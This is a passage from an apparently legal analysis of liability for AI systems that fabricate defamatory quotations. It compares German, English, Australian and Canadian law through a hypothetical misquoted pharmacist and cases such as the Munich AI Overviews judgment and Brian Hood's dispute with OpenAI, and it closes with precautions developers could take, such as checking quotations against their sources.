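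It is also easier to establish a company's fault under German law than under American law, which requires claimants to identify an individual with the necessary state of mind. German courts have long expected publishers to have a suitable person check stories that carry a high risk of defaming someone, and they treat failure to arrange this as the publisher's own fault. If a court applied that duty to AI search, a company could be negligent simply for having no quotation check. No German court appears to have done so yet.

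### Google in Munich

The most important AI case so far is a judgment of 28 May 2026 by LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts. The claimants were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. If someone typed the shop's name into Google, the autocomplete function suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, meaning "scam". The court record gives this sequence:

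- On 20 January 2026 an AI Overview answered that search with "Yes". It said the shop was known for dubious business practices, connected it with two other firms, described "subscription traps" and told readers not to pay unjustified demands.
- On 26 January a second overview added surprise bills after phone calls that many people could not remember.
- On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal warning. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they submitted it again through Google's online form.
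- On 10 February, by the publishers' account, the search produced a text that was similar in its main points.
- On 24 February Google asked for more information.

The publishers swore that they had no connection with the two firms. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, but it concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the firms. The model had apparently confused companies with similar names, much as Google's AI probably confused James Keene with a suspected killer.

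Google's main defence relied on rules protecting companies that carry other people's content. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act exempts a company from liability for information it stores for its users, so long as it does not know of anything illegal and acts promptly once it does. Under a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine operator similarly has to act on a search result only after specific notice of an obvious violation. Google said the overview was a kind of search result and that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation.

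The Munich judges disagreed and held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They noted that the overviews had their own wording and structure, opened with an answer to the user's question and ended with advice. Above all, the overviews made claims that no linked page contained. The judges gave three reasons for refusing to extend the search-engine rule. Google cannot contact the author of every web page, but it can compare its own summary with the pages behind it. People need search results to use the internet, but they can manage without AI Overviews. And if Google were not responsible for claims that no third party had made, the victims would have nobody to sue.

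The point about comparison matters most for Ruiz. Comparison is the same precaution as the quotation check, and a German court has now treated that kind of check as something a search company can do.

Even if the hosting exemption had applied, it would not have fully protected Google. Article 6 leaves courts free to order a host to end an infringement. In 2019, in a case about Facebook insults against the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the EU's Court of Justice held that these orders may also cover posts with equivalent content, provided the host does not have to make its own assessment of each one. This partly addresses the problem that a model may rephrase the same falsehood every time.

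### The label and the fines

Google also argued that sensible users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a statement does not become acceptable just because a reader could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which must be accurate for people who never open the paper. The overviews had the heading "Overview with AI", but their text contained no hint that the content might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

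A developer could still argue that the result would change if the output clearly expressed doubt about a particular sentence, because the judges relied partly on the absence of such doubt. The general warning that helped OpenAI in *Walters* looks like a much weaker defense in Munich.

Two other parts of the reasoning favour claimants. Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, a burden the U.S. Supreme Court does not let courts place on defendants in cases on matters of public concern. Reviews from unhappy customers did not prove them true. The judges also gave the overview's opinions less constitutional weight than a person's, because an algorithm had produced them and they did not reflect anyone's conviction.

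By the time of the hearing the overviews had changed, and newer ones told readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm. The judges still issued the order because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared, and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. For each breach, Google can be fined up to €250,000 or its managers detained for up to six months. The court rejected the publishing house's complaints about two of the ten statements, one because the overviews did not contain it and the other because it was not damaging enough for Google to carry the burden of proof.

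Fault matters again when a court enforces an order. A German court can fine a company only for a culpable breach, so a developer that installed a good filter but still missed a reworded version of the quotation would have an argument against paying. It would have to show that it did everything possible and reasonable.

### How much weight Munich can bear

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory is also new. The judgment is a preliminary injunction that rests on sworn statements and documents, and it awards no damages. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) lists the injunction as in force, and there appears to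 be no appeal decision yet.

The judges also left open whether a duty to check begins only when someone complains. They thought the question worth considering but did not decide it, because the publishers had complained twice. An appeal court may have to decide whether the duty depends on notice. If it does, Ruiz would have to write to the developer before asking for an order. That would still be far easier than proving actual malice, because the judges saw no reason to limit the duty to obvious violations.

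The case did not concern a quotation either, so a developer could argue that the Munich ruling does not apply. The ruling depends on the words being Google's own, whereas quotation marks attribute them to somebody else. But if no interview exists, nobody else said the words, and Ruiz would have nobody else to sue, which is the gap that troubled the judges. The argument works better where a real newspaper misquoted Ruiz and the AI answer copied the misquotation accurately, because Ruiz could then sue the newspaper and the answer would look more like an ordinary search result.

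Two earlier cases point in similar directions. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave a user a list of German groups that it said depended on state funding. The list included the campaign organisation Campact, which denies receiving any public money, and Grok cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports as sources. On 23 September LG Hamburg (2025), the regional court in Hamburg, ordered the operator to stop making the claim, without a hearing and with the same maximum fine. The operator had the chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The court held that the operator had adopted the chatbot's words by presenting them on its own account. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German, for German users and about a German association.

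The Hamburg judges thought users would be more inclined to believe Grok because it describes its statements as based on facts. A developer that advertises "verified" answers should expect courts to reason the same way.

In the third case, a group of doctors sued in Frankfurt over an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. On 10 September 2025 the court refused an injunction because the passage, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports. The doctors had sued under competition law, arguing that a dominant search engine must not obstruct other businesses. The judges thought a false overview could do that, and heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes this as an opening for companies. It would not help a hospital pharmacist, who isn't competing for clicks. But the requirement to read the whole passage applies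 to every claimant. If the AI answer about Ruiz went on to say that no record of the interview could be found, a court might reasonably find no false statement in it.

### Accuracy as a data-protection duty

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives Ruiz a legal route that does not depend on reputation. Companies that process personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A quotation attributed to a named pharmacist is information about that pharmacist, so an invented one seems plainly inaccurate, even the flattering one about checking every dose twice. The Munich publishers could not use this law because it protects only human beings.

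noyb, an Austrian privacy group, invoked the duty in two complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained in Austria on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person but this would remove accurate information too. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also included true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children.

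Noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model to stop it producing such errors, and pay a fine. Data-protection authorities can order all of these, and can restrict or ban the processing. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Decisions can take a long time. The Austrian authority passed noyb's first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company, and the Irish regulator had not decided it nearly a year after it was filed.

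OpenAI's objection has some merit, because a language model holds no record of Ruiz that an engineer can open and edit, and the duty of accuracy requires only reasonable steps, not impossible ones. But the developer of an AI search service can check the output before displaying it, without changing the model, and the law covers the output as well. A task force of European data-protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that telling users that ChatGPT makes mistakes is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

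Authorities cannot award Ruiz compensation, but courts can under the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company owes damages only if it was at fault, but that fault is presumed unless the company proves otherwise. The claimant must prove actual harm, though the same court had held earlier that year that the harm need not be serious. Ruiz could therefore recover for modest distress that would not count as grave under the German personality right. GDPR damages only compensate, so they lack the deterrent element from *Caroline*.

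The Court of Justice went further in *Russmedia* (2 December 2025). An advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. It should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. The hosting exemption did not excuse it from these duties.

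The Court of Justice only answers questions of law in a case like this. The Romanian judges then decide on compensation, which a first court had set at €7,000. Still, if a site that only displayed a stranger's advertisement carries this much responsibility, a developer whose model wrote the sentence will struggle to claim less. But the advance checks in *Russmedia* concerned sensitive data, such as facts about a person's sex life or health. A pharmacist's supposed admission about work is not in that category, so Ruiz would rely on the general duty of accuracy.

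### Ruiz in a German court

The first step is cheap. Ruiz's lawyer sends the developer a warning with a screenshot, a sworn statement that no interview took place and the newspaper editor's letter, and demands a signed undertaking backed by a penalty. If the developer does not sign, the lawyer should apply quickly for an injunction, because Munich courts generally expect an application within a month of the claimant learning of the statement. The loser pays most of the costs, which depend on the value of the dispute. The Hamburg court set that value at €10,000 in the Campact case. An American negligence claim that needs expert witnesses would cost Ruiz far more.

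| Remedy | Fault | Does it matter that Ruiz is mayor? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Not required | Hardly |
| Correction | Not required | Hardly |
| Lost earnings | Intent or negligence | Hardly |
| Money for injured dignity | Weighs heavily, and the infringement must be grave | Yes, either way |
| GDPR compensation | Presumed unless the developer disproves it | Hardly |

German politicians must tolerate harsher opinions than private citizens. A critic may say, without justifying it, that Mayor Ruiz is unfit to run a hospital board. But a false quotation is a claim of fact, and under *Böll* it has no constitutional protection, whoever is misquoted. Böll was one of the country's best-known public voices. The Federal Court of Justice had held his ability to answer through the media against him, but the Constitutional Court overturned that judgment.

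German criminal law sets heavier penalties for defaming politicians, including those in local office, over their public role. These offences require intent, so they do not apply to a developer whose staff never saw the fabricated quotation.

The mayor's position still affects damages for injured dignity. A fabricated confession by an elected official may spread further and do more harm, which makes the infringement graver, but a mayor who can correct it at a press conference may need money less. On the original facts, neither version of Ruiz should expect such an award, because only one stranger read the answer, whereas Soraya and Caroline were on magazine covers.

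German law does not help a claimant who lives in Ohio and is unknown in Europe. The Munich court had jurisdiction because the publishers had their centre of interests in the city. A claimant who wins in Germany may also have trouble collecting in the United States, where the SPEECH Act of 2010 bars courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech protection. The Act gives little protection to a developer with offices and customers in the EU, because Germany and the other member states can enforce the order there.

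## Claims in England, Australia and Canada

An English libel claimant can win damages without proving that anyone was at fault, which is seldom possible in Germany. The same is broadly true in Australia and Canada, which inherited English common law. If Ruiz worked at a hospital in Leeds, the developer could not avoid liability by saying that none of its staff had written or read the quotation. It would have to prove one of several defences, most of which depend on how it behaved.

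### The case of Artemus Jones

The House of Lords dealt with unintended libel in *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909, usually cited by its 1910 report). In a *Sunday Chronicle* sketch of a French seaside resort, the writer mentioned a man called Artemus Jones and asked who would guess from his behaviour there that he was a churchwarden at Peckham. The writer and the editor thought Jones was fictional. But a barrister named Artemus Jones had once written for the paper under that name, and he sued. Friends testified that they had taken the article to be about him, and a jury awarded him £1,750.

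The newspaper's lawyer argued that the question was whom the writer meant. Lord Loreburn, the Lord Chancellor, asked whether it was instead who was hit. He held that a publisher who acts in good faith, and even reasonably believes the words are true, has no defence if readers who know the circumstances would reasonably think the words defame the claimant. He said the publisher's "remedy is to abstain from defamatory words."

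An AI developer is in much the same position as the *Chronicle*, but worse off because the claimant is easier to identify. Jones had to persuade a jury that readers connected him with an imaginary churchwarden, whereas the AI answer gives Ruiz's name, job and hospital. In Jones's case, carelessness affected only the amount of damages. Lord Loreburn let the heavy award stand partly because the jury could infer some recklessness from the fact that Jones had worked for the paper.

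Later courts applied the rule to mistaken identity. In *Lee v. Wilson* (1934), a Melbourne newspaper misreported evidence of bribery against a constable named Lee as evidence against "Detective Lee", and the High Court of Australia allowed two detectives of that name to sue. In *Newstead v. London Express* (1940), an English paper correctly reported the bigamy conviction of a Harold Newstead of Camberwell. Another Harold Newstead from the same district could still sue, although the jury put his damages at a farthing. An AI system that merges two people with similar names makes the same kind of mistake.

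Parliament softened the strict liability rule in 1952 by letting an innocent publisher offer a correction and an apology. In *O'Shea v. MGN* (2001), a judge refused to apply the rule to an advertisement for an adult website whose model happened to look like the claimant, because having to check that a photograph resembles nobody else would be an impossible burden on free expression. A developer might cite that case, but a service that names Ruiz can check its output about Ruiz.

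### Is the developer a publisher?

Ruiz first has to show that the developer published the quotation. The best English precedent for the developer is *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), in which a judge held that Google had not published the snippets under its search results, because its software had chosen the words automatically and nobody at Google had authorised them. A developer can say the same about the Ruiz answer. But unlike that answer, the snippets were extracts from other people's web pages, so somebody else had written them and could be sued. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), the media lawyer Paul Tweed will rely on a similar distinction in a proposed group action, arguing that chatbot output is new material and so falls outside the protection English law gives to hosts.

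No English court seems to have decided the point, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered it in a legal statement on harm from AI, published in July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led body chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England. 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* lists a libel barrister among the statement's drafters. The statement does not bind judges, though they have followed the Taskforce's earlier one on crypto-assets.

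According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), only someone the law regards as a publisher of the AI's output can be liable for defamation, and whether a developer qualifies depends on the facts. Anyone who manually reviews the output before publication will be liable as an editor. This rule probably gives developers little reason to avoid checking quotations, because a court may well treat them as publishers anyway, and a program can compare quotations with their sources without manual review.

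Under the *Defamation Act 2013*, an English court can hear a claim against a company based abroad only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. Ruiz should meet that test if based in Leeds but would not if based in Ohio. The *Defamation Act 1996* gives claimants one year to sue, though a judge can extend the period, for example if the claimant found out late.

### Serious harm

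Section 1 of the 2013 Act is the hardest part of Ruiz's English claim. A statement is defamatory only if its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A company must show serious financial loss. Lord Sumption explained that Parliament thought the old rules protected reputation too much and free expression too little (quoted in Wilson, Campbell and colleagues, 2024, *Defamation Act 2013 a summary and overview 10 years on*).

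In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), several newspapers had reported allegations by Bruno Lachaux's former wife that he had been violent. Lord Sumption, giving judgment in the UK Supreme Court, held that a claimant must prove harm as a matter of fact and cannot rely only on the tendency of the words to injure. But a judge may infer harm from the gravity of the words, the number of readers and whether any of them know the claimant or are likely to.

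The words attributed to Ruiz are grave enough to cause serious harm, but only one stranger read them. English judges accept that publication to a single person can cause serious harm, but usually only if that person matters to the claimant. If the reader had been the hospital's chief executive, who then suspended Ruiz, that one answer would probably be enough. If the reader had been a reporter who printed the quotation, Ruiz could also count the newspaper's readers, provided the developer could reasonably have foreseen the repetition.

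According to Enyo Law's summary, the Taskforce considers that both the meaning of the words and the seriousness of the harm depend on context, including any clear warning that AI generated the words and may have hallucinated them. A developer could argue that a user who had read such a warning thought no worse of Ruiz. If an employer suspended Ruiz over the answer, the suspension would be strong evidence to the contrary.

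In practice, the threshold stops many of the claims that fault rules stop in the United States, but it depends on how many people saw the answer and who they were, not on how careful the developer was. Even a careful developer may therefore have to pay damages if the answer reached someone whose opinion of the claimant matters.

### Truth, and what Ruiz really did

Once Ruiz has shown serious harm, the burden of proving truth falls on the developer, because the law presumes a defamatory statement false. Section 2 of the 2013 Act gives the developer a defence if it can show that the imputation, meaning the accusation a reader would take from the words, is substantially true. Here the imputation is roughly that Ruiz knew patients were getting wrong doses and kept quiet. To prove that, the developer would need evidence from the hospital, which it may not have.

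The developer can't rely instead on evidence that somebody else said the same thing. Under the common law's repetition rule, a person who passes on an accusation has to prove the accusation itself. If a satirical website had invented the interview first, proving that the website published it would not show that the accusation is true. But if Ruiz once told colleagues, "We all knew about the doses," the developer could use that as evidence of its truth. An English court would therefore look mainly at Ruiz's conduct, whereas the American material change test compares the published words with the spoken ones.

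English law also has a small separate remedy for false attribution. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to be named as the author of a literary work they did not write. Under an earlier version of this right, the singer Dorothy Squires won £100 in *Moore v. News of the World* (1972) over a first-person newspaper article she had not written. Claimants need not show damage to their reputation, so the right could in principle cover a flattering invention. A nine-word sentence is probably too short to count as a literary work, but an AI system that invented a whole interview or a signed column might well infringe the right.

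### The belief that section 4 requires

Section 4 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the defendant "reasonably believed" that publishing that particular statement served the public. Medication errors are plainly of public interest, so the difficulty is in the defendant's burden to prove that it held this belief and that the belief was reasonable.

The section concerns the publisher's belief about the statement complained of, and nobody at the developer had seen that statement. A general belief in giving people answers about their local hospital may therefore not be enough. At a newspaper, an editor has read the article even if the owner has not. The Act also requires judges to make allowance for editorial judgement, but no one exercised any over the AI's answer.

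No one at the developer had any belief about the quotation. This makes the mayor's case difficult in an American court, but it should count against the developer in an English court, where the developer has to prove a belief.

A more generous judge might accept a belief about the service as a whole. The developer would then have to show that the belief was reasonable and face questions about how often its model invents quotations and why the developer did not check them. This would be close to the negligence inquiry in Ruiz's American claim, except that the developer would bear the burden of proof and pay for the evidence.

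A defendant can also lose the defence after publication. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr said in a 2019 TED talk that Arron Banks, who had funded a Brexit campaign, had lied about a secret relationship with the Russian government. A judge held that the public-interest defence covered the talk until April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted that there was no evidence of the suspected offences. In *Banks v. Cadwalladr* (2023), the Court of Appeal held her liable for serious harm that the talk, still online, caused after that date. By the same reasoning, a developer that had a reasonable belief at first could lose the defence once it read a letter from the local paper's editor saying that no interview took place.

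### Distributor or author

The common law treated newsagents differently from newspapers, and section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 updates that distinction. A defendant has a defence if it was not the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher, took reasonable care, and neither knew nor had reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory publication. The defendant must prove all three conditions.

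The Act defines an author as the originator of the statement, but excludes anyone who did not intend it to be published at all. It also says that someone who only operates a system by which a statement is "retrieved, copied, distributed or made available" electronically is not an author, editor or publisher. A developer might argue from these provisions that the model originated the words, that no person intended them, and that the company merely ran the system that made them available.

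None of these arguments is strong. A company that sends every answer straight to the user intends its output to be published, even without knowing what the output will be. The provision about electronic systems seems to be written for systems that carry an existing statement. When the bill was in draft, the Lord Chancellor's Department explained that the clause was for technicians who process and transmit an author's words, the modern equivalent of the old carriers. In the Ruiz case, the developer would be carrying words that no one had said before.

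Even if a court treated the developer as only an intermediary, the developer would still have to prove reasonable care, so the missing quotation check would again be relevant. A further rule bars claims against intermediaries if the claimant could practicably sue the author, editor or publisher instead, but Ruiz has no such person to sue.

### The offer of amends

In England, a developer that accepts it made a mistake can resolve a claim more cheaply under sections 2 to 4 of the Defamation Act 1996, which Parliament designed for innocent publishers. Before serving a defence, it must offer in writing to publish a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation and costs. If the claimant accepts, the suit ends and a judge sets any sum the parties can't agree on. In *Nail v. News Group Newspapers* (2004), the Court of Appeal approved a 50% reduction in compensation for a publisher that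 had used this procedure.

If Ruiz refuses, the offer is a complete defence unless Ruiz shows that the developer knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to Ruiz and was false and defamatory. The Act presumes that the developer had no such knowledge or reason. In *Milne v. Express Newspapers* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that carelessness is not enough to defeat the defence, and that the claimant must show something like deliberately ignoring the truth. This is the closest English law comes to the American actual malice test, which decides whether a public official recovers anything. The English test decides whether a claimant may turn down a correction, an apology and reasonable compensation, and it applies equally to private individuals and public officials.

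The procedure suits AI errors well because no one has to explain how the model came to write the sentence. However, a developer who relies on a refused offer cannot use any other defence, and a correction is hard to deliver if the company doesn't know who read the answer.

### Ruiz before and after a letter

If Ruiz did not keep quiet about any errors, we can compare the original answer with one the service repeats after Ruiz has sent the developer a denial and the editor's letter.

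| Step | Who must prove it | First answer, read by one stranger | Repeated answer, read by Ruiz's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Ruiz | Probably not shown | Probably shown |
| Truth | Developer | Fails | Fails |
| Public interest | Developer | Doubtful, since nobody held a belief about the statement | Fails |
| Innocent distribution | Developer | Doubtful, since no one else wrote the words | Fails, since it now had reason to know |
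| Offer of amends | Ruiz, to defeat it | Ruiz could not safely refuse | Ruiz could probably refuse and sue |

If Ruiz is a mayor, the steps are the same. English law lets politicians sue on the same terms as anyone else, although *Derbyshire County Council v. Times Newspapers* (1993) prevents the council itself from suing. A mayor may find it easier to prove serious harm, because more of the people who ask about the hospital will be voters.

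Even if a claim failed on serious harm, Ruiz could still demand that the developer correct or erase the quotation, because the UK kept the GDPR's duty of accuracy when it left the European Union.

### What the Law Commission has said

In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, raised the concern that there may be situations in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm caused by an AI system, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The paper proposed no reforms, as MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI's impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) notes. In libel, such a gap in liability would arise only if judges decided that the developer was not a publisher, because a claimant could then have no one to sue.

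The Law Commission's *Product liability* page has since set out a consultation on reform that runs until 14 January 2027. The law firm Freshfields quotes the Commission's view that the 40-year-old regime "has not kept pace" with digital technology. The regime covers death, injury and damage to private property, and Enyo Law reports the Taskforce's view that it covers AI only inside physical products. Adding software to the regime would not help Ruiz unless Parliament also added harm to reputation.

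When asked in 2025 for a special rule on AI libels, the UK government replied that existing defamation and data protection law applies and that it was monitoring the common law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Brian Hood and OpenAI

The closest real counterpart to Mayor Ruiz is Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne. In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and reported that it was bribing foreign officials. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told Hood that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party and said he had been convicted and spent 30 months in jail. Hood told a local newspaper that several of the surrounding paragraphs in ChatGPT's answer were entirely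 correct.

Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI on 21 March 2023 and, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Australian Mayor Threatening Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Libel*, gave it 28 days to fix the errors. Australian claimants generally have to send such a letter, called a "concerns notice", before they can sue. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood says OpenAI ignored the letter at first and later relied on a small disclaimer on its website. Meanwhile, the company corrected its newer model and made the older one return an error message when a user asked about Hood's past.

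Hood dropped the case in early 2024. He said cost was a large part of the reason, and the corrections had also limited the damages he could expect. Wilding (2024), a media law academic in Sydney, adds that it would have been difficult to prove that the accusation had reached anyone beyond the first user, or at least enough people to justify substantial damages.

Most Australian states have also had a serious-harm rule since 2021, modelled on the English one. The claimant must prove the harm, and a judge can decide the issue before trial. Prompt correction therefore protects a developer by limiting the harm and giving the claimant less reason to spend money on a lawsuit. Worldwide news coverage gave Hood some of the vindication that a court judgment could have given him, but Ruiz the pharmacist could not count on such coverage.

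### Who publishes in Australia

The High Court of Australia takes a broad view of publication. Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, sued several media companies over comments that members of the public had left under news stories on the companies' Facebook pages. In *Fairfax Media v. Voller* (2021), the Court held by five votes to two that the companies had published the comments because they had helped to communicate them by running the pages and inviting comment. The companies did not need to know what the comments said. A developer that supplies the remarks itself, rather than hosting other people's, would therefore have little chance of denying publication.

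In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), the Court reached the opposite result, but on facts that help developers less. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, complained about a search result that linked to an old newspaper article. The Court held, again by five to two, that Google had not published the article merely by helping people find it. The Ruiz quotation differs because it appears in the AI answer itself, not in someone else's article that the reader reached through a link.

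State parliaments then passed new protections for internet companies, which took effect from 2024 in New South Wales, Victoria and elsewhere. A "digital intermediary" has a defence if it ran an accessible complaints system and, after a written complaint, took reasonable steps within seven days to prevent access to the material. The defence fails if the intermediary was motivated by malice, and an author or originator of the material cannot be an intermediary. Search engines have a separate exemption for automated results that only identify a web page, for example by its title, a link or an extract. An invented quotation isn't an extract from anything, so an AI developer would probably have to argue, as in England, that a statement can have no originator.

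The publisher's fault matters in the remaining defences. Australia copied England's public-interest defence in 2021, including its requirement of a reasonable belief. In Mayor Ruiz's case, a developer could also try the defence for discussion of government and politics that the High Court recognised in *Lange v. Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997). The publisher must have acted reasonably, which normally means having grounds to believe the statement, trying to verify it and asking the person concerned for a response. The service did none of these before attributing a confession to the mayor.

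### Responsible communication in Canada

Canadian common law starts from the old rule almost unchanged. Once a claimant proves that the defendant published defamatory words about them, the court presumes that the words are false and harmful. There is no general serious-harm threshold. In *Hill v. Church of Scientology* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the American actual malice rule.

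The Supreme Court of Canada added a defence to defamation in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). Peter Grant, a businessman, wanted to build a private golf course on his estate. The *Toronto Star* quoted a neighbour as saying that everyone thought it was a "done deal" because of Grant's influence and political ties. A jury awarded Grant $1.475 million. The Court ordered a new trial and held that a publisher is not liable if the subject is of public interest and the publisher was diligent in trying to verify the allegation. Jurors consider how serious the allegation was, how urgent the matter was, how reliable the source was and whether the publisher sought the claimant's side of the story. The defence is open to anyone who publishes, including people outside the press.

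This test may suit a careful AI developer better than the English one, because diligence depends on what the defendant did. A service that searched the paper's archive for the interview, confirmed the match and withheld anything it could not find could claim to have tried to verify the quotation, even if no human was involved. That argument would be hardest to make for a serious accusation, which calls for the most diligence, because programs rarely contact the person they are about to quote. The defence would fail for the Ruiz developer, which checked nothing.

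Ontario also allows defendants to seek early dismissal of a suit over speech on a matter of public interest. The claimant must then show, among other things, harm serious enough to outweigh the value of protecting the speech. Ruiz could have to meet that test with evidence of only one reader.

The Canadian suit that came closest to testing these rules against an AI developer has ended. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI Overview. It said he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet, and was on the sex offender registry. MacIsaac says the material came from articles about another man with the same surname. The First Nation apologised publicly, and the summary no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal.

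MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), he argued that Google should not have "lesser liability" because its own software had published the statements. He also claimed that the overview was defectively designed, which in Canada would have required proof of negligence. Because of the cancelled concert, MacIsaac could point to someone who had read the statements, a financial loss and a clear link between the two, which few claimants against AI companies have been able to do.

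MacIsaac filed a notice ending the case on 29 July 2026. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* that neither side immediately explained why. As a result, no Canadian court examined what Google had done to tell the two men apart.

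## What each standard requires of developers

The same AI service answers questions about private people and public officials, in England as well as Germany. The developer must prepare for every fault standard because it cannot know which one will apply to the next person the service misquotes.

| Standard | What triggers the duty | What step satisfies it | What a warning is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
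| US negligence | Releasing a service that will foreseeably misquote people | A practical check that a careful company would use, with records of how well it works | Some evidence of care, and sometimes an argument that the reader did not believe the words |
| US actual malice | Knowing or seriously doubting that a particular quotation is false, usually after a complaint | Reading the complaint, looking into it and making an honest attempt to stop the quotation | Very little, because it says nothing about what anyone believed |
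| Product liability | Releasing or updating a design when a practical safer one exists | Adopting the safer design | It may answer a claim of failure to warn if it is specific, but seldom excuses a design that was easy to fix |
| German order to stop | Publishing a false statement as the developer's own; courts have not settled whether a complaint must come first | Signing an undertaking backed by a penalty, then keeping the statement from coming back | Almost nothing, unless the answer expresses doubt about that sentence |
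| English-type strict liability | Publishing damaging words, which in England and most of Australia must also cause serious harm | Not publishing them; afterwards, a correction and an offer of compensation. In Canada, diligent verification is a defence | It may reduce the harm, but does not excuse the publication |

Product liability is mostly theoretical for now, because neither American nor EU product law compensates people for damage to reputation. Actual malice is the only standard under which a developer's duty usually begins with a letter from the victim, so a company that relies on handling complaints well has addressed only part of its legal risk.

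Warnings are easy to add, but they do little for the person misquoted. Volokh, writing for Reason, points out that a disclaimer can't work as a contractual waiver of liability, and Ruiz has no contract with the developer anyway. Quinn Emanuel advises developers to warn users when the model lacks access to the information they asked for, and such warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*. With quotations, though, a warning could count against the developer. A service that can print "no source found" beside the words attributed to Ruiz could also leave the words out, and a claimant would say the label shows the developer doubted them.

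### Before release

The developer first needs to find out how often its service invents quotations and whom it attributes them to. In 2023 this risk seems to have been missing from safety testing. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 covered hate speech, advice on self-harm and instructions for violence, but Volokh, in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, noted that it did not mention libel, defamation or reputation. He suggested that a company that can suppress offensive but lawful text might be acting unreasonably if it ignores text that the law has long treated as harmful. He also cited *Gonzalez v. Autoliv* (2007), a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury could count as evidence of a design defect.

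The test questions should concern people like Ruiz. A model's training data contains thousands of real quotations from a president and perhaps none from a hospital pharmacist, so a test about famous people would make the service look safer than it is. Some questions should also assume an interview that never happened, such as "What did Dana Ruiz tell the paper about the dosing errors?" The service should answer that it found no such interview. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government also recommend testing any output that profiles or summarises individuals.

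The developer should keep its test results and its reasons for adopting or rejecting each safeguard. A jury may later compare the service with a version that had a quotation check. If the developer rejected that check because tests showed it removed too many genuine quotations, it can use these records to explain its decision. The developer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the search index, since a court could treat each update as a new release.

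### Checking a quotation before anyone reads it

One precaution Volokh proposed in *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023) was to check that any quotation in an AI program's output exists in its training data. In many of his tests at the time, most quotations that the programs attributed to particular people or sources were wrong. If checking proved infeasible, he suggested, a program could stop using quotation marks except when a user wants fiction. He also suggested that a program could recheck any output that accuses someone of misconduct. He made this suggestion after ChatGPT told him that a law professor faced allegations of plagiarism, then apologised and withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail.

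The check is easier for a search service, because the service fetches pages before it answers and can compare a quotation with those pages. For the Ruiz answer it would work like this:

1. The program finds the words that the answer credits to a named person. Quotation marks are the main sign, but it should also pick up indented passages and anything that follows "Ruiz said:", and skip titles.
2. It opens the page that the answer cites. If the answer names the local paper without linking to an article, the program searches the paper's archive.
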